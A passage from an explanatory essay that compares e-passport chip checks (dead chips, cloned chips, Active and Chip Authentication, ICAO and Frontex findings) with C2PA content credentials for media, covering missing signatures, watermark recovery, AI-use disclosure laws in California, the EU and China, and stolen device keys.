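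A newsroom that publishes a fake loses some of its reputation and sometimes has to retract a story, so it has a reason to check. It handles far fewer important files than a platform and can spend an hour on one picture. It also has good ways to verify a picture without a manifest, such as phoning the photographer, comparing the scene with maps and searching for earlier copies. A manifest would help most with pictures from strangers, but those usually arrive through apps that have stripped it, so for now the newsroom seldom has one to check.

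Insurers look more like the banks that verify passports with a phone, because an insurer that pays for damage shown in a faked photograph loses its own money and can set conditions for the claim. It could require customers to photograph the damage in its own app, which would sign the picture immediately. The insurer would then control the signing and the checking, so it would not need C2PA's trust list or any platform's cooperation. It would still need to guard against customers using the app to photograph a picture on a screen.

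A mistaken decision harms the parties rather than the court, so each party has a reason to test the other's evidence. Since 2017, a rule of evidence in American federal courts has let a qualified person certify that a digital copy matches the original, usually by comparing their hashes. Checking a manifest as well would add little to the cost of a trial. But the check will mostly happen when someone disputes a file, because parties often agree that a photograph is genuine and argue about what it means.

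### Laws on provenance

Legislators can require checking where checkers have little to gain from it. Some laws apply to the company that makes the media, and others to the platform that distributes it.

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | AI services | Add visible labels and labels in the file's metadata | 1 September 2025 |
| China's labelling measures | Platforms | Look for the metadata labels and tell users what they find | 1 September 2025 |
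| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers | Mark output in a form that machines can detect | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers | Mark output and offer a free tool for checking it | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, disclose it and let users inspect it | 1 January 2027 |
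| California AI Transparency Act | Sites that host AI models | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required marks | 1 January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Embed provenance data by default in new devices | 1 January 2028 |

California and the EU deliberately timed their rules to take effect together. State Senator Josh Becker worked with EU lawmakers on them, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026). The EU's Article 50 does not require platforms to check for the marks that AI providers must add. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. A voluntary code of practice supports Article 50. Its first draft, published in December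 2025, asked AI providers to combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks because no single method was reliable enough.

China does require platforms to check. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform must add a visible notice. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the file to be AI-generated, or the platform finds signs that it is, the platform must show a weaker notice. The rules also forbid maliciously deleting, altering or forging the labels. But they do not require the label to be digitally signed, so a platform can comply by reading the kind of unsigned field that Instagram appears to rely on.

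The original version of California's law, passed in 2024, covered AI providers with more than a million monthly users and was due to start in January 2026. AB 853, a 2025 amendment, postponed the start to August and added the duties on platforms, according to the text published by the California Legislature. On 30 September 2026 the state enacted another amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. It removed the million-user threshold, so the law now covers anyone who makes an AI generator that the public can use in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

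From January, large platforms' main duties, as LexBlog summarises them, will be to detect provenance data in the content they distribute, provide an interface that discloses it, and let users inspect it easily. The 2025 amendment also bars them from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, where keeping it is technically feasible. These rules address several of the failures in The Washington Post's Sora test.

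None of the three duties, as summarised, expressly requires the platform to trace the signer's certificate, whereas the Schengen Borders Code does require this for chips. A Californian platform that displayed a manifest from an unlisted signer might meet its duty to disclose the data without giving viewers any way to tell whether the signer was genuine. Regulators and courts may read the duty to show information about authenticity as requiring more.

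Limiting platforms' duties to widely adopted standards resembles the European exception for missing certificates. Platforms could not reasonably support every private format. According to CalMatters, AB 2713, a bill from California's 2026 session, would state explicitly that platforms need not act on provenance data unless it follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Under such a rule, Apple's reference images might fall outside the platforms' duties if they do not use C2PA's format. Some of the affected companies sit on C2PA's steering committee, which gives them influence over which data the rule would cover.

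Penalties are modest for companies of this size. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation in its entry *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. If regulators counted each day as one violation, a platform that ignored a duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million. The total could be far larger if a court counted each unlabelled video separately.

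## What happens when the signature is missing

California's new duties on platforms cover provenance data that a file still carries when it arrives. If a file arrives without any, the platform has nothing to detect or disclose, but it still has to decide how to treat the file. A fallback is what a checker does when a signature is missing or unreadable, or when the checker has no way to verify it. Border officers need a fallback for a passport whose chip doesn't respond. Viewers use one, mostly without thinking about it, whenever they look at an ordinary picture.

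A forger who can choose between the signature check and the fallback will choose the easier one. Suppose, for illustration, that a false chip has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a full signature check, while a false passport with no working chip has a one-in-five chance of getting past an officer. The forger will bring the passport with no working chip. Longer signing keys would not reduce the forger's one-in-five chance, but stricter inspection of passports without working chips would, as would a rule that nearly every passport must have one.

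### Passports with dead chips

The ICAO working group paper *Processing Travellers Presenting ePassports that Fail to Read* (2007) reported general acceptance that a passport remains valid if its chip cannot be read. It asked states to confirm this for every case without evidence of deliberate damage. Chips and antennas break by accident, readers go offline, and holders may learn of a fault only when they reach the border. The paper called it "perverse" to penalise these travellers, or to let people with chipless passports through more easily than people with newer ones. It cited the precedent of the machine-readable print on the photo page, which also fails at times without anyone being refused entry for it.

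The group set out the practical steps a year later in ICAO's *Guidance to Border Control Authorities on Handling ePassports that Fail to Read* (2008). The officer should scan the passport again, preferably on another reader, and then examine the document and its holder more closely. A failed chip alone "should not be a reason to refuse entry". The group expected some fraudsters to disable chips to prevent validation, so it told border agencies to keep relying on the booklet's physical security features. It also wanted passport offices to withdraw passports whose chips cannot be read.

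American rules also distinguish damaged chips from failed ones. The State Department's *Electronic Passport* (2005), the regulation that introduced American e-passports, allows a passport to be invalidated if its chip is damaged, but offers a free replacement if the chip fails. According to the television station CBS 8, the department still says a passport with a failed chip is valid until it expires.

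An officer often cannot tell whether a chip was damaged or failed on its own. Biometric Update's *When digital identity fails* describes this uncertainty as an operational problem in itself, because it lengthens inspections and complicates risk assessment. European officials who answered the Frontex questionnaire were divided on how likely non-functioning chips were to lead to unauthorised entry. Of the respondents, 2 thought it very likely, 19 likely and 14 not likely, and the published percentages imply that another 12 gave no rating. Many also argued that disabling a chip is a poor strategy because it draws attention to the holder.

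That reply holds only where officers try to read the chip and act on the failure. Experts at the Warsaw workshop rated a purposely broken chip as the second-highest risk in its group, although some pointed out that officers often did not read chips anyway. On a scale from 1 to 25, they rated the lack of rules for sending travellers to secondary inspection after a failed check at 12 on average, and the lack of a standard procedure for chips that do not read at 10. A guard had about ten seconds per traveller and might let someone through despite the failure if the booklet looked fine. The researchers observed that this undermines the security the chip adds.

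A dead chip is stronger evidence of forgery when genuine chips rarely fail. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 passports are false and that 9 of those 10 have dead chips. If one genuine chip in a hundred has failed, about 100 honest travellers will also present dead chips, and only 8 percent of the dead chips will be in false passports. If one in a thousand has failed, the figure is 47 percent. In both cases, refusing everyone with a dead chip would turn away more honest travellers than people with false passports. Inspecting them all thoroughly would mean examining 109 people in the first case and 19 in the second, which a border post can manage. ICAO's rule makes sense as long as border officers carry out that inspection.

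### Older passports and identity cards

A passport that never had a chip produces the same silence as one with a dead chip. The machine-readable lines name the issuing state but do not show whether the booklet contains a chip. ICAO's *ePassport validation roadmap tool* therefore recommends programming inspection systems state by state:

| Valid passports from that state | What the system does | Message if no chip responds |
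|---|---|---|
| None have chips | Does not look for a chip | Not an ePassport |
| Some have chips | Tries to read one | Authentication Failed – Check if ePassport |
| All have chips | Tries to read one | Authentication Failed |

In the middle row, the officer decides, and can look for the chip symbol that ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015) requires on the front cover of every e-passport. A simpler design in ICAO's *System Requirements* shows the same message for a passport with no chip and one whose chip has an electrical fault, so the officer can't tell from the message which it is.

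Fallbacks also apply to working chips. If a border agency lacks a state's certificate, ICAO says the agency's system may skip passive authentication, compare the chip with the printed page and alert the officer that it could not check the signature. If a state revokes a document signer certificate because of fraud, up to 150,000 passports may fail the check, most of them genuine. ICAO's options for the receiving state include treating all of the issuing state's passports as non-electronic and giving officers more freedom to overlook failures. Both would shorten queues by relaxing the check on a state's passports soon after someone had abused one of its signing keys.

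In Europe a forger could also forge a national identity card instead of a passport, since EU citizens may cross the external border with either. In 2011 the Frontex researchers found that these cards were less standardised than passports and often less secure, and they questioned whether strengthening the passport further would achieve much while the cards stayed as they were. Workshop participants suggested either requiring passports at the external border or setting minimum security standards for the cards. The EU chose to set standards. New identity cards have had to contain a chip since August 2021, and most older cards must go out of use by August 2031.

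### How passports retire the fallback

ICAO recommends that no passport be valid for more than ten years. A state that switches entirely to e-passports can therefore leave its old ones in use until they expire. The United States and Canada both did this, according to the archived State Department page *What is an Electronic Passport?* and the Government of Canada's *The ePassport*. If such a state issues ten-year passports at a steady rate, 70 percent of its valid passports will lack chips three years after the switch, 30 percent after seven years and none after ten. EU states had to issue e-passports from August 2006, so their last ordinary ten-year passports without chips should have expired by August 2016.

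After that date, a missing chip in a French passport is an anomaly, and the officer knows this because the passport names France as its issuer. A missing chip would mean very little in a passport from a state that switched to electronic passports last year.

Governments can also make the fallback less convenient before they remove it. Since April 2016, citizens of Visa Waiver countries who have no e-passport have needed a visa to enter the United States, according to The National Law Review's *e-Passport Mandatory for Visa Waiver Program* (2016). The Schengen Borders Code, as published on EUR-Lex, lets visitors from outside the EU register at self-service kiosks for the Entry/Exit System, the EU's record of border crossings, only if the whole certificate chain confirms the data on their passport's chip. Other visitors have to register with a border guard.

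Basic Access Control is an older method of unlocking a passport's chip using the lines printed in the passport. States must withdraw every passport that supports it by 1 January 2038, even unexpired ones, according to Identity Week's *Deprecation of Basic Access Control*. Until then, border systems have to support both the old method and its replacement.

Photographs don't expire as passports do, so unsigned ones won't be phased out in the same way. Signing is also voluntary, since C2PA designed its standard for "opt-in" adoption. California's rule for new cameras, due in 2028, won't affect pictures taken with older ones. An unsigned file also has no named issuer, so a checker can't look up whether it should have a signature.

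A narrower equivalent is possible where a checker knows who should have signed. If a broadcaster promised that every clip on its website would carry its signature from a certain date, a missing signature on a clip downloaded directly from that site would be suspicious. A missing signature on the same clip on a social platform would prove nothing, because platforms usually strip the manifest. An insurer that accepts only photographs from its own app can reject every unsigned picture from the first day.

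### Proof of origin and disclosure of AI use

Content Credentials do two jobs with one file format. A proof of origin connects a picture to the camera, person or publisher behind it. A disclosure of AI use tells viewers that a generator made or changed it. The two jobs differ in who benefits from keeping the record:

| | Proof of origin | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A news agency signs a photograph | An AI company signs its generator's output |
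| Who wants the record to survive | The agency and anyone relying on the picture | Viewers, and users who have nothing to hide |
| Who gains if it disappears | A rival who wants to present the picture as their own | Someone passing the picture off as real |
| What a missing record means | Nobody has proved the origin | The picture may or may not be AI-made |

Travellers carry their passport chips to the border themselves and want them to work, because a working chip gets them through a gate. But someone passing off an AI video as real wants its provenance record gone before anyone checks. If passport chips contained only a list of the holder's past refusals of entry, border agencies would probably see many more chips that don't work.

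A passport forger may also want a chip that doesn't respond, but nearly all honest travellers' chips work, so a faulty one stands out. Millions of people post files that never had a signature, so a fake video without one attracts no attention.

California lawmakers have tried to close this gap by requiring disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where that is technically feasible. Young and colleagues at Microsoft think no current method can meet this standard. They report that novices can remove visible marks and that sophisticated attackers can defeat even the best invisible ones. They also expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no disclosure.

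Disclosure still helps when people aren't trying to deceive. Someone who posts an AI-made picture as a joke has no reason to remove the record, and if the record survives, the platform can label the picture when others repost it as news. But checkers make a mistake if they treat a missing AI record as evidence that a picture is real, because a deceiver who removes the record then avoids the label and also makes the picture seem more credible.

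### How much a missing signature reveals

Whether checkers should distrust unsigned media depends on how many honest people sign. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and 950 of the deceptive ones are unsigned. The other 50 carry a valid signature, perhaps on a misleading picture from a real camera. The number of unsigned deceptive images stays at 950 however many honest people sign.

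| Share of honest images signed | Honest images unsigned | Deceptive images unsigned | Deceptive share of all unsigned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,550 | 950 | 10% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 950 | 17% |
| 95% | 450 | 950 | 68% |

In the first row, honest and deceptive images are equally likely to be signed, so a missing signature is no evidence either way. One image in ten is deceptive whether or not it is signed. When half of the honest images are signed, five out of six unsigned images are honest. About 89 percent of honest images have to be signed before an unsigned image is more likely to be deceptive than honest. IPTC found manifests in 0.22 percent of the web images it sampled, so an unsigned picture today deserves no more suspicion than any other.

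The presence of a signature becomes informative much sooner than its absence. With half of the honest images signed, the platform has 4,500 honest signed images and 50 deceptive ones, so about 1 percent of signed images are deceptive, a tenth of the overall rate. Signing can therefore help a news agency vouch for its own pictures long before a missing signature is a good reason to distrust someone else's. This assumes that deceivers don't start signing more often as people come to trust signatures.

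The passport system moved through these rows as old booklets expired, and it reached the last one only because governments controlled issuance and every old passport had an end date. A mistake also does less harm at a border, where an officer can question the traveller and examine the booklet. A platform that examined 9,500 of every 10,000 pictures more closely would be checking nearly all of them by hand.

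### Recovering a lost manifest

A missing manifest may be recoverable. C2PA's standard allows the signer to keep a copy in an online manifest repository and link the picture to that copy through a watermark or a fingerprint. C2PA calls the result a Durable Content Credential.

A watermark is an identifier embedded in the picture or sound through changes too slight for people to notice. Because it is part of the content, it can survive compression and other routine processing that discards the manifest. It holds little data, usually a reference number or a short fact such as "AI-generated". Detection is probabilistic, so software will sometimes miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. Black-and-white images still lack a robust watermarking method.

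A fingerprint is a short value that software calculates from the content, without adding anything to the file. The software then looks for similar values in a database. Unlike an ordinary hash, this value, called a soft hash, is meant to stay nearly the same after resizing or compression. Different pictures can produce the same value, so C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found this way. The database is also expensive, particularly for video, where the operator may have to store values for every frame.

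Suppose a generator makes a picture, embeds the number 4711 as a watermark, hashes the result, signs a manifest containing the hash, and stores a copy of the manifest. A website then drops the manifest without changing the picture's data. The checker reads 4711, fetches the stored manifest and finds that the hash still matches, so the recovered manifest is as good as the original. If a platform instead shrinks the picture, the checker can still read 4711 and fetch the manifest, but the hash no longer matches. The picture probably descends from the registered one, but the checker cannot tell from the hash whether someone only shrank it or also replaced a face.

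Young and colleagues worked through such cases under favourable conditions, assuming that a company generates and signs the media on secure servers, uses all three methods and cross-references their databases. They listed 60 combinations of what a checker might find after various attacks and errors, such as a manifest that matches, fails or is missing, or a watermark that leads to a matching manifest or a wrong one. Only 20 combinations allowed high confidence. In all 20, either the manifest is present and passes every check, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

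Fingerprints never produced high confidence. A small edit may change the meaning of a picture without changing its fingerprint, so the team reserved this method for forensic investigators. A watermark alone was not enough for high confidence either, because only the exact hash shows that the file is the one the signer signed. The share of combinations that succeed doesn't predict how often checks will succeed, since some combinations are much more common than others. The team expected most files, for now, to give no usable result because nobody had signed them.

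The hash requirement also makes recovery less useful for social media, where platforms routinely change a file's resolution or quality. Most manifests recovered from these copies would fall into the lower-confidence group, unless the platform signed a new manifest for its own version.

A missing signature is a serious loss for proof of origin, since the viewer wants to know that the picture is unaltered. A rough match may be enough to disclose AI use, because a shrunken copy of an AI-made picture is still AI-made. Young and colleagues nevertheless recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default. With only a watermark to go on, a tool might label a real photograph as AI-generated because someone used an AI program to remove a speck of dust. They accept that providers must choose between showing fewer, more reliable results and more, less reliable ones.

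If neither method finds anything, a checker can try AI detectors, programs that estimate from the content itself whether a generator made it. The Microsoft team speculated that its own detectors could be about 95 percent accurate on known generators when nobody was trying to fool them. If all the deceptive images and none of the honest ones in the table's first row are AI-made, such a detector would flag about 900 deceptive images and 430 honest ones. About 68 percent of the flagged images would be deceptive, the same share that near-universal signing would achieve. But studies that the team cites found that determined attackers could push some detectors' success rates below 70 percent, and in some cases below 30 percent. The team also warned that people will trust a good detector most, so its misses will do the most damage.

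### People who cannot or will not sign

As more media carries signatures, viewers may grow suspicious of media that doesn't. Young and colleagues raise this concern about people who film human rights abuses without access to signing tools. These people often have intermittent internet access or none, and the most secure signing happens on a company's servers. A device can sign offline, but the team concluded that a device without protected hardware cannot support high-confidence results. Footage from a witness with a cheap phone may therefore have no signature, or one that checkers have reason to discount.

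Some people who could sign have good reasons not to, such as protecting a source. If a repository keeps a copy of the manifest, another organisation may know where and when someone took a picture. C2PA leaves privacy policy to whoever runs the repository.

The last row of the table does not show what would happen to these people. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 images come from a region where nobody can sign, and 30 of them are deceptive, the same rate as everywhere else. All 300 are unsigned, so an unsigned image from that region still has a 10 percent chance of being deceptive. Among the other 1,100 unsigned images, 920 are deceptive, or 84 percent. A platform that cannot tell where images come from would apply the average of 68 percent to all unsigned images, and so would greatly overestimate the deception in images from that region.

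A traveller from a Visa Waiver country who has no e-passport can apply for a visa at a consulate. Nobody offers a comparable service to everyone with an unsigned video, though a newsroom or human rights organisation may take up a particular video and establish by other means where and when it was filmed. Young and colleagues suggest that, if suspicion of unsigned media spreads, checking tools could display an explicit message that provenance "cannot be asserted" and leave viewers to judge by other evidence. They also call for research into how people respond to a mixture of signed and unsigned content.

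## Copies that carry a valid signature

Unlike a dead chip, which gives the border officer nothing to verify, a cloned chip passes passive authentication. Cloning copies all the readable data from a genuine passport chip onto another chip, including the state's signature and the document signer certificate. The check therefore succeeds even if the border agency traces the key back to the issuing state.

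In the earlier RSA example, the hash was 4 and the state's signature was 16. Anyone who reads the chip can copy the data and signature onto a second chip, where the check will again give 4. The signature covers only the data, so it doesn't depend on which chip stores it.

### Clones and altered chips

News reports have used "cloning" for two different things. A true clone keeps the original holder's name and photograph, because changing either would break the signature. A forger who wants another face on the chip has to sign the new data with another key, and that chip fails as soon as somebody traces the key. Chip authentication, which tests for a secret key that nobody can read out, has the opposite blind spot:

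| Chip | Photograph on it | Tracing the key to the state | Chip authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The rightful holder's | Passes | Passes, if the passport supports it |
| Exact copy | The rightful holder's | Passes | Fails |
| New data signed with a forger's key | Anyone's | Fails | Can pass, since the forger also chooses the chip's key |

### The demonstrations of 2006 and 2008

In August 2006 Lukas Grunwald, a consultant at the German security company DN-Systems, told the Black Hat conference that he had copied the data from his own German passport onto another chip. To a passport reader the copy looked like the original, according to The Register's *How to clone the copy-friendly biometric passport* (2006). Grunwald had not changed the data or forged a booklet. He called the passport's whole design "totally brain damaged". ICAO had already conceded in its technical documents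 that comparing the chip with the printed lines "does not prevent an exact copy of chip AND conventional document".

American officials took the same position. Frank Moss, who ran passport services at the State Department, said that the specifications were not meant to prevent cloning and that the chip was one more way to authenticate the passport's holder (RFID Journal's *Industry Group Says E-Passport Clone Poses Little Risk* (2006)). Randy Vanderhoof, director of the Smart Card Alliance, an industry group that included the supplier of America's passport chips, compared using a clone to presenting a stolen passport. Ari Juels of RSA Laboratories, who was not in the passport business, also thought the demonstration showed nothing new. He compared cloneable passports to a database that protects its records against alteration. Anyone can claim to be a person in the database, so its security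 depends on comparing the claimant with the record.

Jeroen van Beek of the University of Amsterdam caused more alarm with tests he carried out for The Times in August 2008. He copied the chips of two British passports in under an hour with £60 of equipment, according to ASIS International's *Britain's E-Passports Can Be Counterfeited* (2008). He also produced chips with photographs of Osama bin Laden and a suicide bomber. The reader software that ICAO used accepted them as genuine, according to *Cloning e-passports* by the European digital rights group EDRi.

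Unlike the cloned chips, the bin Laden chip held new data and therefore needed a new signature, which came from a colleague, Peter Gutmann. In *Re: Kiwi expert cracks chip passport* (2008), a message to a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann explained that the team had never touched the chip in a genuine passport. They had made a fictitious passport that the reader accepted, as with the Elvis Presley chip. The Register's *Researcher gives Elvis and bin Laden fake e-passports* (2008) noted that such a chip would pass only where the reader did not check signatures or the border agency lacked the certificate needed to check them, which described "quite a number of borders" at the time.

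The British Home Office replied that nobody had shown a change to the data within a chip, which agrees with Gutmann's account. According to *Home Office faces new ID cards controversy*, it also argued that a counterfeiter would have to replace the chip and that the booklet's physical security features prevented this. EDRi says the Home Office had always argued that border checkpoints would discover faked chips because they would not match the key in an international database.

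The database argument works against the bin Laden chip, provided that border agencies have the keys. Britain belonged to ICAO's directory but was not due to start using it until 2009, and meanwhile relied on exchanging certificates directly with other states. The argument fails against a clone because the clone's signature matches the real British key. The Home Office's only defence against clones was the booklet's physical features, which help only if somebody examines them. Thieves had also stolen 3,000 blank British passports the week before the tests, and these already had the special paper and printing that are hard to imitate.

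Van Beek claimed less than the headlines did, saying the team was not suggesting that terrorists could do this to all passports then or would be able to soon.

### Who could use a clone

A clone is useful at an unattended reader, or to somebody who resembles the holder closely enough to fool an officer. The Smart Card Alliance's *ePassport Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) overstated the resemblance needed when it said that the information in a copied passport was no use to an attacker who was not the holder's identical twin, unless the attacker altered it. When Frontex researchers asked how likely lookalike fraud was to lead to unauthorised entry, 8 respondents answered very likely, 12 likely and 17 not likely.

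Vanderhoof's comparison with a stolen passport also leaves out that the owner of a copied passport still has the original and so has nothing to report. Border agencies can look for a stolen passport because its owner usually notices the theft and reports it.

Copying could also give an impostor a choice of faces. Suppose that an automated gate wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 people who present somebody else's photograph. An impostor with one stolen passport has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through. If the impostor could choose from 700 copied chips, the chance that at least one photograph would satisfy the gate is

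1 − 0.999<sup>700</sup> ≈ 0.50.

If the gate wrongly accepts only one in 10,000, the figure falls to about 7 percent, but a stricter gate also turns away more honest travellers. The calculation treats the 700 comparisons as independent and ignores staff who watch the gates. It shows why the Frontex researchers worried most about clones at gates that accept loose matches.

The questionnaire asked how likely cloned chips that pass only passive authentication were to lead to unauthorised entry. Four respondents answered very likely, 14 likely and 15 not likely. Judging by the published percentages, another 14 gave no rating. The 18 who answered likely or very likely were 55 percent of those who gave a rating but 38 percent of all 47 respondents. Respondents' comments partly explain the split. Some assumed that the border system would also perform chip authentication and so catch the copy, while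 others noted that many passports did not support it. The study nevertheless concluded that cloning was "a serious concern".

### How chip authentication detects a copy

Electronic passports have two standard methods for detecting copied chips, Active Authentication and Chip Authentication. In both, the state gives each chip its own key pair when it issues the passport. The public key is stored in a data group, so the state's signature covers it along with the name and photograph. The secret key is stored in a protected part of the chip, which can calculate with the key but never releases it.

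In Active Authentication, the border system sends the chip an unpredictable number, called a challenge, and the chip signs it. Suppose the chip's public key is *n* = 77 and *e* = 7, and its secret number is 43. The system sends 2. The chip divides 2<sup>43</sup> by 77 and returns the remainder, 30. The system divides 30<sup>7</sup> by 77, gets a remainder of 2, the number it sent, and accepts the chip. A clone has the 77 and the 7, which are part of the readable data, but not the 43. A recording of the earlier answer does not help either, because the next border system might send 5, and an answer of 30 would still give 2.

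In Chip Authentication, the chip and the border system calculate a shared secret instead. Suppose both use the public numbers 23 and 5. The chip's secret number is 6, and its public key is the remainder of 5<sup>6</sup> after division by 23, which is 8. The system picks its own secret number, 15, and sends the chip the remainder of 5<sup>15</sup>, which is 19. The chip calculates 19<sup>6</sup> and the system calculates 8<sup>15</sup>, and both get a remainder of 2. They derive an encryption key from that result and use it for everything they send afterwards. A clone that lacks the chip's secret number cannot calculate the shared result, so the exchange fails. Real secret numbers are far too long for anyone to find by trying every possibility.

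According to the Frontex study, the two methods detect copies equally well. Active Authentication gives the border system a signed response that could later prove a particular passport was there. Chip Authentication leaves no such proof, and it encrypts the data passing between chip and reader more strongly than the older unlocking method. ICAO also allows a newer method that combines the copy check with unlocking the chip.

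The only keys either method needs from outside the passport are those for passive authentication, so a border agency that can already trace a passport's signature to the issuing state can add the copy check without negotiating with another state. The signed list of hashes also shows whether the issuing state put a chip key in the passport, so a well-programmed system can treat a chip that fails to respond as suspicious.

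### Support in passports and at borders

Under ICAO's rules, a state "may" build chip authentication into its passports, and an inspection system "may" perform it. Requiring it would have demanded more of every issuing state, because it needs a chip that can do public-key calculations, while passive authentication works with a chip that only stores data.

Since June 2009, EU member states have had to store fingerprints in their passports and protect those fingerprints with a set of controls that includes Chip Authentication. This rule did not apply to Britain and Ireland, and Active Authentication remained optional everywhere.

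About a third of the 21 passport and identity card configurations that the Frontex researchers examined in early 2011 supported neither Chip Authentication nor Active Authentication. Ten states reported unlocking chips at first-line control, while five reported performing Chip Authentication there and four Active Authentication. Experts at the Warsaw workshop gave failure to perform either check an average risk score of at least 10 out of 25. But a failed check did not prove that a chip was a clone. Of five respondents who reported on Chip Authentication with their own country's passports, two had occasionally seen it fail.

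Newer figures come from the identity-checking company Signicat, which logs the passports that people scan with its software. *Cloning Detection in Different Countries*, which uses Signicat's data up to May 2025, reports that support for copy detection is common worldwide, but Britain and the United States are notable exceptions. British passports gained it only in 2016, eight years after van Beek's tests, and 76 percent of the British documents in the data had it. American passports appeared not to have it. The sample reflects Signicat's customers rather than all travellers, but Privacy by Design's *Passport Model Support Table*, a reference for software developers, also lists American passports as lacking copy detection. The passport that the State Department introduced in 2021 has a tougher data page and new physical security features, but its chip still has no protection against copying.

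American officers can compare a passport's photograph with State Department records, which limits how useful a copied American chip would be at an American border. Gates abroad normally don't have these records. The State Department has to replace the old unlocking method before the 2038 deadline anyway, and it could add the copy check at the same time.

The number of borders that now perform the check is unknown. The Schengen Borders Code's wording about the "complete valid certificate chain" does not settle whether they do, because it concerns the authenticity and integrity of the chip's data, and a clone's data is authentic and complete. Companies that verify passports by phone have more reason to perform the check than border officers do, because they might otherwise be unable to tell a copy on another chip from the original.

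### Copying a signed picture

Media files are normally copied in use. A news agency may send the same signed photograph to 500 newspapers, and all 500 copies pass the check, as they should. A second working copy of a passport is suspicious because only one person is entitled to use it. A photograph has no rightful holder, and viewers only need to know whether the signer vouched for its content, which is the same in every identical copy.

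No copy check would be possible for a picture anyway, because a picture cannot calculate an answer to a fresh challenge the way a passport chip can at the border, and the camera that signed it is somewhere else.

A deceiver would gain more by copying only the manifest from a genuine photograph to a fake. The hard binding prevents this. If the genuine photograph's hash is 4 and the fake's is 9, the copied manifest still contains 4, and the checker reports a mismatch. The deceiver could change the 4 to 9 and sign the manifest again, but only with their own key. The result would be more like the bin Laden chip than a clone, and a checker that traces the signer to the trust list would catch it.

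Recovering a lost manifest through a watermark is less strict. If someone managed to copy the watermark from a genuine photograph into a fake, the checker would fetch the photograph's genuine manifest. The hash would not match the fake, but it also fails to match when a platform has shrunk the right picture, so a checker that treated the mismatch as ordinary processing would accept the fake.

Copying also matters when people dispute who made a picture. Someone could remove a photographer's manifest and sign the same picture in their own name, and both manifests could be valid. An earlier time-stamp would support the photographer's claim, but only if the photographer had obtained one and the viewer saw both files.

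### Genuine pictures with false captions

The closest counterpart to a lookalike with a cloned passport is a genuine picture with a false caption. Suppose a news agency signed and time-stamped a photograph of a flood in 2024, and somebody posts the file in 2026 as a picture of a new flood in another city. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the signer is on the trust list. The signature does not cover the false caption, just as a passport's signature does not cover the claim that the person at the desk is the person in the photograph.

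A border officer tests that claim by comparing the traveller's face with the photo on the chip. A viewer could compare the caption with the date and place in the manifest, if the publisher left them in. The time-stamp alone would expose the flood picture, because a file that existed in 2024 cannot show an event in 2026. But an old, unsigned picture that somebody first signed in 2026 would pass this check, because its time-stamp would also be from 2026.

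Existing displays do little to help viewers make this comparison. LinkedIn's pin, for example, would correctly show the tool and the signer of the flood picture. A platform could compare the time-stamp with the date of the post and show viewers the gap. Many old pictures are posted for innocent reasons, so this would be more useful than a warning.

A cloned passport gets one person across a border at a time, but a miscaptioned picture can mislead everyone who sees it. Miscaptioning takes no technical skill, and the picture's valid signature may make the caption more convincing.

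### Keys inside cameras and phones

Copying a signed file does not let anybody sign a new one, but copying the secret key does. What a stolen key is worth depends on what the key signs:

| Secret key | What someone with a copy could do | What the owner can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A passport chip's own key | Make a clone of that passport that passes chip authentication | Cancel one passport |
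| A state's document signer key | Sign false passports in the state's name | Revoke the certificate, so that genuine passports signed with the key also fail |
| A camera's or phone's signing key | Sign any picture as if that device had taken it | Revoke the certificate of every device that shares the key |

A camera's key does the same job as a state's signing key, but the customer carries it, as a traveller carries a passport chip. A state can keep its signing keys in a guarded building, while a camera maker has to sell its keys inside a product that the buyer can take apart. In 2010 the Russian company ElcomSoft extracted the keys that Canon cameras used in an older authentication system, and published altered pictures that Canon's verification software accepted as originals.

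The best protection for a signing key is hardware that can use the key but not release it, as in a passport chip. C2PA's security requirements cover the key, the environment in which the product creates a manifest, and the content as it passes through the product. But the assurance level in a certificate is based on evidence from when the certificate was issued, so it cannot reflect weaknesses found later.

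Giving each device its own key limits the damage from a stolen key, because the maker can revoke one certificate without affecting other customers. If a whole model shares a key, someone who extracts it from one camera can make the signatures from all of them untrustworthy. Nikon's customers lost their certificates together in 2025, although the cause was a flaw in the camera rather than a stolen key.

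Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft. C2PA recommends that signing software get a statement from the certificate authority that the certificate is still good and store it in the manifest. Until the owner reports the theft, the authority will give the same statement to the thief.

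## False content with a genuine signature

A forger who cannot steal a signing key may still be able to get its owner to sign something false. Tracing the key exposes a forged signature, and chip authentication exposes a copied chip. But if a passport office issues a passport to somebody who applied under a false name, every electronic check passes, because the state's signature is valid and the chip is the original. In the earlier RSA example, the state's computer turns the hash 4 into the signature 16 whether the name behind the hash is true or false.

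Signed media has the same weakness. In all the cases below, the signature verifies and the checker recognises the signer, but the content misleads people. Either the signed statement is false, or it is true and people draw the wrong conclusion from it.

| Case | What the signature vouches for | Is that true? | What misleads people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport issued under a false identity | The holder's name and nationality | No | The passport office accepted false evidence, or an official was corrupt |
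| Passport with a photograph blended from two faces | The holder's appearance | Only partly | The photograph resembles two people |
| Lookalike using someone else's passport | The rightful holder's details | Yes | Somebody else presents it |
| Camera that signs a picture it did not take | That the camera took the picture | No | The camera has a flaw |
| Photograph of a screen | That the camera took the picture | Yes | Viewers take the scene on the screen for a real one |
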